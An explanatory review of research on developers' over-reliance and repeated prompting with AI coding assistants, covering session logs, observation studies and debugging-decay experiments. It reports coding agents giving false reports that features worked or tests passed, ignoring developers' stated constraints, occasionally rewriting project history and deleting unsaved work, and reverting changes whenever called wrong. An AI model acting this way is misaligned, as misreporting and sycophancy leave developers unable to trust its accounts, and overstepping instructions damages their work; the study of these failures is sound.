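# Over-reliance and repeated prompting with AI coding assistants: effects on speed and code quality

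## The prompting loop and what counts as over-reliance

An AI coding assistant uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write or change code for a software developer. The developer describes in a prompt what the code should do, looks at the result, and then keeps it, edits it, prompts again or discards it. Each pass takes time and can introduce a mistake, so how much the assistant helps depends on both the model and what the developer does with its output.

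Assistants take three forms. The oldest is completion, in which the tool shows a suggestion in grey while the developer types, and one keystroke accepts it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the research group METR, gives the example of a developer who types the first line of the function `add_two_numbers(a, b)` and gets the suggestion `return a + b`. In chat, the developer writes a request in ordinary language and receives code in reply. A coding agent also takes a request, but it searches the project, edits files and runs commands over many steps before it replies.

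*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) dates the completion generation to 2021–2023, the chat generation to 2023–2024 and the agent generation from 2025 on. GitHub Copilot began with completion and Cursor with chat inside the code editor, but both now include agents (*Agentic Education*, 2026). So a 2022 study of "Copilot users" and a 2026 one may describe quite different work.

### One task through the loop

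In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) watched 21 programmers use the August 2022 version of Copilot, which was a completion tool at the time. One programmer had a correlation matrix, a square table showing how closely each pair of columns in a dataset moves together, and wanted to find the most closely related pair.

The programmer specified the task in a comment: print the indices (the positions) of the largest value, "excluding 1". Copilot generated a line that returned the largest values themselves. The programmer checked it and rejected it. The next prompt asked for "the two features most correlated", and this came back:

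`maxcor = np.where(corr == np.amax(corr))`

The line does find positions, and the programmer accepted it.

Mozannar and colleagues give the episode as an example of someone refining a prompt until the suggestion fits, but the second prompt omitted the words "excluding 1". Every column correlates perfectly with itself, so the table's diagonal is all 1s, and the accepted line looks for the largest number anywhere in the table. Given columns for height, weight and age, it matches each column with itself. Unless the programmer had already blanked out the diagonal, the answer is useless, and no error message appears.

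A programmer who notices the problem can edit the code (one extra line sets the diagonal to zero), prompt again with the missing condition, or discard the suggestion and write the code by hand. If they miss it, they will accept the suggestion, so catching the error depends largely on how they check the code. Running the line on a tiny table with a known answer would expose the fault immediately. Glancing over the output may or may not reveal it, as *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one study in which inspecting data by eye worked as a check and another in which it made people overconfident in wrong results.

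Checking also took more time than any other single activity. Mozannar and colleagues had programmers label recordings of their own sessions, and verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, compared with about 14% for writing new code and 4.2% for waiting. Activities that exist only because of Copilot took 51.5% in total. These shares are out of date, since they come from set tasks of about twelve minutes with an early tool. The order in which programmers accept and check suggestions has probably changed less. They often accepted a suggestion first and meant to check it later, sometimes only because accepted code appears in colour, which is easier to read than grey. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked beforehand. In almost half of the cases where they put off checking, they did not check immediately after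 accepting, so an error could easily remain in the code.

In chat, more of the effort goes into writing the request, and *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) cites earlier work that found writing prompts to be a bottleneck. With agents, the whole loop is longer. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using agents on their own projects and asked each to draw how they worked. The developers planned the job in writing, watched the agent or did something else while it ran, then reviewed the result. If something was off, they prompted again when they had left out a requirement or had a bug to report. They fixed it by hand when the change was small or when they expected more prompting to be inefficient, and one said of a manual fix, "It was faster for me."

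Developers tended to discover misunderstandings at the review. A written plan never holds everything the developer has in mind, and the agent fills the gaps with assumptions that nobody sees until the work is done. By then there may be a lot to read. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a developer finds that an agent has changed a function call by mistake, rejects that edit, and still has five more to review. Re-prompting can also lose requirements at this scale, much as it lost "excluding 1". In the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues also analysed, one developer described "scope drift over long sessions", in which the agent builds each fix on its own earlier assumptions.

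### Three meanings of over-reliance

People use "over-reliance" for at least three habits, with different costs.

In its narrowest sense, over-reliance means accepting wrong output. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, trace this to users who overestimate the system or underestimate themselves. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, ignoring output that was right. Both also occur when someone else checks the output. On most shared projects, people submit changes as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they join the project. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes over-reliance in these reviews as approving plausible code without adequate scrutiny, and under-reliance as rejecting a useful change despite sufficient evidence for it.

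A developer can also keep prompting after it has stopped helping, which wastes time even if no wrong code enters the project. Mozannar and colleagues wrote of "prompt crafting rabbit holes", where a programmer keeps rewording a request instead of writing the function or searching the web. Some definitions of over-reliance are broad enough to include this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025), for example, counts inappropriate delegation of decisions as well as acceptance of incorrect output. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students who had lost control of their own code often responded by relying on AI even more. One student, asked about verification, described taking the problem to a second model, which "kept giving similar answers". Roughly, a developer over-relies in this sense when continuing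 to prompt is likely to take longer than doing the job another way.

Someone who checks every line can still depend on the tool, in that they are unable or unwilling to work when it is down. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 119 software practitioners what would happen if they came to work and found no language model available. Forty-five described slower or more laborious work, and 35 expected little or no difference. The researchers classed 19 answers as over-reliance, including one from a respondent who would simply wait until the model came back. Most of these answers seem to describe attachment to a convenient tool. The tick-box answers look more alarming, with more than half of respondents choosing "often" or "very often" on most of the addiction items, but the same people's written answers rarely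 described any loss of control. The wording of some items probably contributed to this mismatch. One asked how often respondents had "ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted LLMs", which combines several behaviours in a single item.

How much reliance is too much also depends on the developer's goal. *Offloading Score* (2026) takes understanding as the goal and tests people on the code they have just submitted, treating an average mark of "partially correct" as good enough. A developer who accepts only correct code could still fall short of that mark. Falling short hardly matters for a throwaway script, but it might matter more than speed for a system that someone has to maintain for years.

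### Trust, reliance and complacency

The idea of over-reliance is older than language models and comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which they defined as over-reliance on it, from disuse, meaning neglect or underuse. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

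Lee and See also distinguished trust from reliance, which later work on coding assistants sometimes conflates. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is what the person does. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Developers may also rely on a tool they do not fully trust. In a survey by de Souza Santos and colleagues, most respondents would not put a model's code into production without human review, yet about half often or very often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues. A survey that finds low trust therefore does not establish how much people rely on the tool. Lee and See wanted trust to be calibrated, so that it matches what the automation can do, and specific,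 so that confidence in one function does not spread to all the others.

Complacency is lax monitoring of automation that usually works. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice is not enough to overcome it. In Park and colleagues' study, one developer planned the next task while an agent ran, and another sometimes watched YouTube. This only loosely resembles the conditions in the review, because developers, unlike pilots, can take their time checking the automation's work after it finishes.

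Practitioners use the word more freely. Thoughtworks' *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2024), an entry in the software consultancy's guide to technology, warned that a few good experiences with an assistant tempt developers to review less carefully. The warning was based largely on suspicion about industry trends. Awan (2026) tested the idea by measuring the behaviour of 669 developers in 103 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) before and after they adopted agents, and comparing them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Coding effort held steady and testing improved somewhat. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the comparison repositories, so researchers without that comparison would probably have blamed the agents. These results are evidence against the idea that developers stop trying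 once they adopt an agent. They are weaker evidence on whether developers accept wrong code, because someone can write more tests and still let a faulty function through.

### A hundred suggestions

Over-reliance in the narrow sense can be calculated. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Developer A accepts all of them. Developer B reads them and accepts 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Developer C also accepts 75, but without reading any, and ends up with 60 right and 15 wrong.

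| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (share of all 100 accepted) | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Over-reliance (share of the 20 wrong accepted) | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| Under-reliance (share of the 80 right rejected) | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Wrong share of accepted code | 20% | 6.7% | 20% |

B and C have the same acceptance rate, but C's accepted code contains three times as many errors, so acceptance rate alone does not measure over-reliance. It may not even measure acceptance well, because programmers often accept code just to read it. Mozannar and colleagues suggested counting the accepted code that is still there after, say, ten minutes.

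A more accurate assistant can also improve the code without reducing over-reliance. If the assistant improves to 95 right and 5 wrong, A still accepts every error, so A's over-reliance stays at 100%. Yet only 5% of A's code is now wrong, a smaller share than B had with the older tool, even though B was careful.

Real output is harder to classify using the table. Somebody has to know which suggestions were right, and a set of six edits with one mistake is neither right nor wrong as a whole. Passi and colleagues also report an objection to judging reliance by outcomes at all. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, following the system is sensible even on the rare occasion when it errs, but the table would count that occasion as over-reliance. The alternative is to ask whether the user had good reason to expect the system to do better. The objection is weaker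 for code that is easy to check, because a developer who can run a test doesn't have to rely on track records.

### Trials, intervals and speed

Most claims about speed rest on comparisons between work with and without AI. A randomised trial assigns the assistant to people or tasks by chance, so that keen users or easy tasks aren't concentrated in one group. The result usually comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. If a trial estimates a time change of −10% with an interval from −30% to +15%, its data are consistent with both a large time saving and a moderate slowdown.

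Time change is the percentage by which completion time differs when AI is allowed. It is easy to confuse with a change in speed, which is calculated by dividing the time without AI by the time with it. Developers in METR's trial took 19% longer with AI, so they worked at 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84 times, their speed without it. The difference between the two measures is greater when the time savings are large. A GitHub trial that Mozannar and colleagues cite found that developers took 55.8% less time with Copilot, which means they worked about 2.26 times as fast, rather than the 1.56 times that results from treating the time saved as a speed increase.

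## What developers do in logged and observed coding sessions

A trial can measure how long a task took without recording how the developer worked. To study that, researchers either collect session logs or watch people work and ask them to think aloud. Session logs are the prompts, replies and edits that a tool saves while people do their own work. They cover thousands of sessions but leave out whatever the developer thought, read or fixed by hand. Observers catch some of this, but they watch for only about an hour, and the developers know they are being watched.

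### How much of the agent's code developers keep

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, with about 229,000 prompts, from more than 700 public repositories. The 589 developers had installed a logging tool, made by the company Entire, that links each session to the resulting commit (a saved change to the project). About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and about 16% came from Entire's own repository. The developers are early adopters who work in public, so teams with private company code may behave differently.

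The researchers replayed the sessions to work out who wrote each committed line. They took each file as it was before the agent edited it and applied the agent's edits in order. They compared the file before and after each edit and tagged the lines it added as "agent". They then looked for the tagged lines in the version the developer committed. A line that the developer had retyped in another form would count as lost, but this seems to be rare. In 92 of 100 deletions that the researchers checked by hand, the code had not come back in any form.

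Of all the lines that agents wrote, including those they later replaced themselves, 59.4% reached a commit. The researchers call this share coding efficiency. The survival rate, which counts only the lines that agents left in place, was 65.4%. For example, if an agent writes 100 lines and overwrites 9 of them before it finishes, 91 remain. If the developer commits 59 of those, coding efficiency is 59% and the survival rate is 65%. Most of the lost code was lines that developers deleted or left out, about 30 of every 100 that agents wrote.

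Other papers still quote the lower coding efficiency of 44.3% from the first release of the data in April 2026. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it as 44%. Progress in the agents may account for some of the rise of 15 percentage points in five months, but the two releases also cover different people using a different mix of tools. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

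Both figures probably overstate the agents' performance. If a developer abandons everything an agent did in a session, there is no commit, so the log never enters the dataset. Nobody knows how often this happens, but if a fifth of all agent-written lines were in abandoned sessions, the 59.4% would fall to about 48%. The analysis also covers only the 47.7% of sessions in which the researchers could match lines to commits without ambiguity. Survival is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since developers delete good code when their plans change and commit bad code when they miss the fault.

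### Cost, time and security by coding mode

Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by the share of committed code the agent wrote. The agent wrote none of it in human-only sessions, although it may have explained code or helped with debugging. It wrote more than 99% in vibe coding sessions and a share between these extremes in collaborative sessions. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months.

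| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Share of all agent-written lines that reached the commit | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Survival rate | – | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 min | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| New security warnings per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

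Developers kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding. The agent may have produced better output in those sessions, perhaps because the tasks suited it, or the developers may have reviewed it less closely. The researchers acknowledge that the logs can't show which explanation is right, because they look the same whether a developer read every line before approving it or read nothing.

Vibe coding looks wasteful in the cost figures partly because of how they are calculated. The researchers divided cost by all committed lines, including those the developer typed. If an agent writes 100 lines for $2 and the developer types another 100, the cost per 100 committed lines drops from $2 to $1, even though the agent cost the same. The researchers adjusted for the type of request and project, but that doesn't remove this effect.

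The time figures have the same problem. They also leave out any coding the developer did before or after the session, which matters most where the developer wrote much of the code. They exclude pauses of more than two minutes too, so five minutes spent reading a change counts as idle time. The table therefore doesn't establish that vibe coding takes longer than other ways of doing the same job.

The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that checks code for patterns of known security weaknesses, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings. Vibe-coded commits added warnings at nearly four times the human-only rate, which is worrying, though the warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities. A third of them came from one rule about GitHub Actions, the scripts that build and test a project automatically. It flags scripts that refer to outside code by a label that someone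 could later point at different code. The rate across all modes was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, which suggests that vibe-coded commits supplied only a small share of the lines. If some human-only commits contained thousands of lines of copied or generated files, those lines would have lowered the human-only rate.

### How often developers push back

In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in about 3%. The rate of pushback was similar in all three modes, including when the agent wrote all the code. Pushback varied more with the kind of work and reached 74% for changes to user interfaces, where a developer can quickly see that something looks wrong.

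Developers often interrupted Claude Code when it finished planning. It can draw up a plan before it edits anything, and the step that ends planning makes up 0.1% of its actions overall but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Many developers apparently read the plan and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

The 45.7% figure is approximate. A language model classified the messages, and Baumann and colleagues found that it agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. They also instructed the model to count changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", as corrections, even though the agent may have done exactly what the developer first asked.

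Tang and colleagues used a stricter definition and found a much lower rate. They counted breakdowns, in which a developer's message shows that the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. They required quotations as evidence, and a second check eliminated 46% of the candidates. In sessions run from a terminal, most of which came from the first release of the SWE-chat data, they found about one breakdown for every 20 turns, roughly a ninth of the pushback rate from largely similar material. Some of the difference arises because one breakdown can draw several complaints, but the stricter definition probably explains more of it.

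Both numbers miss wrong code that a developer accepts without comment, so neither is an error rate. If an agent writes ten functions, four of them faulty, and the developer notices only one fault, the log contains one complaint, or none if the developer quietly fixes it by hand. Pushback therefore undercounts errors, especially for developers who check least. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per turn declined between February 2025 and April 2026, which could mean that agents improved or that developers stopped checking the code.

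### What goes wrong, and who puts it right

Tang and colleagues found 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions. Of those sessions, 5,785 came from the SWE-chat data, so the two studies are not independent. The rest came from developers who use SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories into the project folder. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 breakdowns and judged 93% of them to be real.

In the most common type of breakdown (38.3%), the agent ignored a rule the developer had set. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, but the agent expanded it into a full migration. In 27.0% of breakdowns, the agent misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of these misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request, like the missing "excluding 1" in the Copilot example, and the agent filled it with a reasonable guess. One developer asked for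 pagination, meaning separate pages, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls.

False reports of success made up 22.6% of breakdowns, and ordinary coding mistakes made up 17.8%. These shares overlap because a breakdown can have more than one form. In a false report, the agent said that a feature worked or that the tests had passed, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. Over the period, broken constraints and false reports grew as a share of all breakdowns, while coding mistakes shrank. The growing share of false reports is a problem for anyone who checks an agent's work by reading its summary.

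The researchers attributed 36.5% of breakdowns to a failure to follow a clear instruction, but they used this label when nothing more specific fitted, so it mostly restates what happened. They traced 15.4% to vague or incomplete requests and 11.1% to agents that acted before reading enough of the project. They could not identify a cause for 26.9%. The language model that assigned the causes agreed with the experts' labels 72% of the time, so small differences between these shares mean little.

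Most breakdowns made extra work for the developer and reduced their trust but did not damage the project. About 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, usually broken code. Only 11 of the 16,118 breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

The logs show a resolution in only 9.3% of breakdowns, or 1,504 cases. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, in 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. The last two figures are probably too low. The researchers found breakdowns by looking for developers' objections, so they would rarely count a bug that the agent noticed and fixed before the developer spoke up. Developers who take over also don't need to say so in the chat.

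### Refining a request turn by turn

In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) classified 74,998 messages that developers sent in 11,579 in-editor chat sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, mostly from small personal projects. They found that 24.8% of messages asked for changes to existing or in-progress code, while 5.9% asked for something new. Another 7.2% redirected an assistant whose code ran but didn't do what the developer wanted.

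A session typically starts with a message of about 1,000 characters that sets out the task. Later messages average half that length, and a third of all messages are 50 characters or shorter. One complete prompt is "Nope, still gray.", which makes sense only in context. Half the sessions end within three messages, but some run much longer, up to 156.

Developers work out some requirements as they go. Some see the result and realise they left something out, while others change their minds or change another part of the system. A long run of prompts can therefore be an ordinary way of working out what to build. The longest unbroken run of such refinements was 27 prompts, and the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the developer was making small improvements or repeatedly attempting the same thing.

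Failure reports, which made up 24.0% of messages, are easier to interpret. Developers pasted an error message or described a symptom, such as a table that "doesn't update until I refresh", and seldom included a diagnosis. They were 2.9 times as likely as usual to report a failed fix straight after describing a symptom, and they often went on to describe another symptom.

The researchers suggest that a message like "still not working" is a low-effort gamble. It takes a second to write, and if the assistant finds the fault, the developer doesn't have to look for it. This seems right for the first attempt or two. But each failure is some evidence that the assistant lacks the information it needs, and another "still not working" gives it almost no new information.

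Only 4.0% of messages asked the assistant to review code or inspect how it ran. Developers may have checked code themselves outside the chat, but the exports can't show how often. They don't reliably log when someone accepts or rejects a change, and they contain no record of developers testing pages in the browser.

### Why developers prompt again

In early 2025, Kumar and colleagues observed 19 Microsoft developers using the Cursor agent on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in projects the developers already knew. Most had never used a coding agent before. Of the prompts that asked for code changes, 52% asked the agent to refine something it had already written.

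One reason was that developers remembered what they knew about the project when they saw the agent violate it. They included such knowledge in 49% of prompts for new changes and 65% of prompts for refinements. One developer told the agent about a version number, "Usually we don't set an upperbound", a detail few people would think to include in a first request. The gap was wider among participants in managerial roles (45% and 75%), perhaps because they were used to delegating a task and commenting on the result.

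Some developers also planned to prompt many times, splitting the issue into steps and checking each one before asking for the next. They used more prompts than those who handed over the whole issue at once (11.0 per issue against 7.0), and they succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38%. Success meant that the developer was satisfied with the fix. The developers chose their own approach, and someone who can divide an issue into sensible steps probably already understands it better, so the method may explain only part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a high number of prompts isn't necessarily a sign of trouble.

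More experienced agent users seem to work in small steps too. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 professionals and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. Two of the observed developers had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across all 13 was 1.8 steps per prompt.

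When the result needed a correction, these professionals differed on whether to prompt again or edit the code themselves. One asked the agent to make the change in order to "keep everything in the chat context", so that the agent would know about it later. Another edited by hand to avoid explaining everything again.

Developers learn less from re-prompting an assistant that agrees too readily. One developer in the study by Kumar and colleagues lost confidence in the agent because it would revert a change as soon as someone called it wrong. If the agent does this whether or not the objection is right, its agreement is no evidence of a real fault. Another participant got around this by asking questions, such as whether a change had any negative consequences, and discovered problems in the code.

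### How they check

Huang and colleagues watched 13 professional developers use AI agents. Nine were working in their own field with code the agent had written, and all nine reviewed every change by reading the edits line by line, running tests or trying out the interface. One wrote his own code and used the agent for explanations. The other three were working on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the running program instead, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. Watching the program is a reasonable way to catch a button that does nothing, but it is less likely to catch a security hole or a faulty calculation that produces a believable number.

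The share of SWE-chat sessions that count as vibe coding, 41%, is a poor measure of how many people have stopped checking, because the SWE-chat researchers measure only who wrote the lines. Huang and colleagues use "vibing" to mean trusting the agent without careful review. Five of their nine careful reviewers asked the agent to make their corrections. If the agent wrote practically everything they committed, their sessions would count as vibe coding in SWE-chat, even though they had read all of the code.

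The professionals may also be unusually careful. The researchers found 12 of the 13 through their own contacts, and people who know they are being watched have a reason to look diligent. The survey's respondents, who came from the user communities of AI projects, said they modified the agent's code about half the time.

The Microsoft developers watched the agent live during 84% of prompts, and for 23% of prompts that was the only check they made. After replies that changed code, they read the changes 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time. Testing by hand had no visible link with success. Developers who did it resolved 10 of 19 issues, and those who didn't resolved 6 of 10. But these samples are small, and people probably test more when something is already going wrong.

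These habits differ from those seen with earlier completion tools. Early research on Copilot distinguished acceleration, in which programmers know what they want to write and use suggestions to write it faster, from exploration, in which they are unsure how to proceed and use suggestions to find options. In both cases they judged a few lines at a time. Mozannar and colleagues found that the programmers they recorded spent over a fifth of their sessions judging suggestions.

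Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, found signs that developers with AI check code more by running it and less by reading it. They gave 76 people, mostly students with some industry experience, 25 minutes for a programming task with several parts. Afterwards the participants watched recordings of their own screens, divided them into intervals and labelled what they had been doing in each. Compared with the 14 people who worked without AI, the 62 who used it labelled about 10 percentage points more of their intervals as running code and 15 points fewer as reading and comprehension. They also edited their prompts more. Because intervals can differ in length, these percentages don't measure time spent. METR's analysis of the screen recordings from its trial is a better source for that.

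The two groups differed from the start, because the researchers put people who had rarely or never used AI for programming in the group without it. The results within the AI group are therefore more informative than a comparison between the groups. Of the 62 people in the AI group, 32 finished every part of the task, but only 10 got every part right, so 22 finished with at least one wrong result. Some of them may have known this and run out of time. Others presumably thought they were done, and their chat logs could look like those of successful sessions throughout.

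### When they give up

Developers in the study by Kumar and colleagues were reluctant to discard the agent's work, rejecting its changes only 10% of the time and returning to an earlier point in the conversation on only 15% of issues. Some doubted that this was wise. One wrote that people who keep asking the agent to fix things it made up may end up following it down the wrong path, and that explaining the task in more detail or going back to an earlier version would be better. The researchers had asked everyone to use AI for all their tasks, so the study probably understates how readily developers give up on the agent in ordinary work.

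Even experienced developers can keep prompting for a long time. One professional in the study by Huang and colleagues reported trying "30 times" to get an animated banner right, without success. Another refused to "waste time" debugging certain errors with an agent. Both could judge how much work the job would take by hand. Beginners often can't, so it is harder for them to tell when another prompt would be slower than doing the work themselves.

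In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked 21 students and 5 professional developers to build a web page with ChatGPT, with no time limit. The page had 13 parts, from a profile picture to a form that saved its contents. The researchers classed 92 of the exchanges (58%) as failures. Some answers were wrong or incomplete, some gave the participant too much information, and in others ChatGPT had lost the context of the conversation. Seventeen of the 26 participants gave up on ChatGPT.

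People who got unhelpful answers had 11 times the odds of giving up, which is equivalent to going from a 9% chance to about 52%. This estimate comes from only 26 people, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. Each additional prompt was associated with a 17% lower chance of giving up, but this doesn't show that prompting more keeps people going, because people who quit early have less time to send prompts.

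The first participants used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The researchers later repeated the task with six professionals using GPT-5.1. It was better at producing some pieces of code in one go, but the same kinds of failure appeared when the work took several steps. Chat logs from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period show a similar pattern. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, examined 378 coding conversations and found that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and that more of the later messages dealt with errors. Harder problems produce longer conversations, so length may not be the cause. Tests without a human can separately isolate whether the code itself gets worse with repeated attempts.

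Developers can also start a new chat instead of prompting again or giving up. In the editor sessions, Tang and colleagues found that developers often continued the same kind of work in the next session, which suggests that they wanted a clean start more than a new task. A report that a fix had failed was 5.2 times as likely as usual to follow another such report within a session, but only 1.2 times as likely across the break between sessions. The new chat may have solved the problem. Another, simpler explanation is that the assistant in a new chat has not seen the earlier attempts, so the developer has to describe the fault from the beginning instead of just saying that it is still broken.

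## What repeated prompting does to the code when no human steps in

Researchers isolate the effect of repetition by replacing the developer with a script. The script runs the model's code, sends back the error message or a standing request such as "improve this code", and repeats this a fixed number of times. The researchers can then test every version, which they can't do with a chat log alone. But the script can't correct the model's misunderstandings about the project, so these experiments are closest to a developer who keeps pasting in errors without diagnosing them.

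### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested 18 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each model wrote a solution and, if it failed the tests, got up to five more attempts to debug it. For each attempt, the researchers calculated the share of the still unsolved problems that the model now solved. They then fitted a curve to those shares:

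E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

Here E₀ is the success rate at the start, t is the number of debugging attempts, and λ is the rate of decay. The half-life, the number of attempts after which the success rate has halved, is ln 2/λ. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, λ was 0.4624, which gives a half-life of 1.5 attempts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, λ was 1.33 and the half-life was about half an attempt. Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts.

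The success rates did fall that fast, but it's questionable to call this a decline in "capability". Suppose a model faces 100 bugs, and its chance of fixing each one stays the same on every attempt. That chance is 90% for the 60 easy bugs and 5% for the 40 hard ones.

| Attempt | Easy bugs left | Hard bugs left | Bugs fixed (on average) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 56 | 56% |
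| 2 | 6 | 38 | 7.3 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 36.1 | 2.3 | 6% |

The success rate drops by almost 90% because the easy bugs have run out, although the model is exactly as good at the third attempt as at the first. An exponential curve also fits this example well, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) of about 0.97 over six attempts. Adnan and Kuhn call anything from 0.9 upwards excellent. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model got worse. The two explanations differ mainly in the later attempts, where the example levels off at 5% and an exponential curve approaches zero, but by then so few problems are left that the difference would be hard to see.

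The index can also make a strong model look bad. Llama 2, the weakest model in the test, had the slowest decay (λ = 0.12, though with a poor fit) but solved only 11% of the problems in six attempts. In *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), by Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, GPT-4 was fixing almost nothing more by the third attempt, while a smaller Qwen model was still fixing bugs at the fifth. The researchers suggest that the more capable model solves the tractable problems early, leaving fewer for later, which is the same effect as in the table.

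### Fresh starts

Adnan and Kuhn tested whether clearing failed attempts from the conversation changed the success rate of nine of the models. If the mix of easy and hard bugs fully explained the decline, clearing them would make no difference, because an easy bug would still have a 90% chance of being fixed and a hard one a 5% chance. They kept the total at six attempts, but partway through they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. They used each model's curve to choose when to do this, once where the model had lost 50% of its initial success rate and once where it had lost 80%.

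| Model | Continued prompting | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

All nine models did better with the later restart than with continued prompting. With the earlier restart, seven did better and two did slightly worse. The smallest differences could be chance, since 0.6 percentage points is one problem out of 164, and repeated runs of a similar system varied by about a point. The largest gain, 16 more problems solved by Llama 3.1, is hard to attribute to chance. So for some models, continuing the conversation did make results worse in a way that the mix of bugs can't explain. The failed code may have kept the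 model on the wrong approach, or the error messages may have been less useful than a new idea.

The models and the benchmark are old, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved all 164 problems essentially within two attempts, which left too little data to fit a curve.

Work from 2026 does not support a general rule of restarting rather than repairing code. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) compares the two options on 27 kernels, small programs that run on AI chips, starting from model-written versions that nearly worked. A specialised debugging agent repaired 18 of them in one trial. Three fresh generations solved 11 and used about five times as many tokens, the chunks of text by which providers charge. However, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) cites earlier work in which fresh attempts beat repair once researchers counted the resources used to produce feedback, and argues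 that any test of repair should include fresh attempts on the same budget.

Repair is least promising when the model has followed bad advice. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) repeatedly gave five models incorrect instructions about their code, then gave them five passes to repair the damage. Most of the damaged problems never recovered, and most of the recoveries came in the first two passes. A developer who has confidently told an agent to fix the wrong function should probably restore the version from before that message instead of asking for another repair.

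### Instructions spread over many turns

Research outside debugging suggests why a long conversation can hurt performance. Laban and colleagues (2025) found that models did substantially worse when they received instructions bit by bit over a conversation than when they received them all in one prompt, a result now known as "lost in conversation". Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models have this gap.

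Laban and colleagues blamed the losses on unreliable models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blamed them on a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and reduced them with a method aimed at that gap. *Found in Conversation* fits their view that the models already have the ability. It uses a model's own answers to full prompts to teach it to answer the same requests when they arrive in pieces. Small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then reached 92–100% of their single-prompt performance without help from a stronger model.

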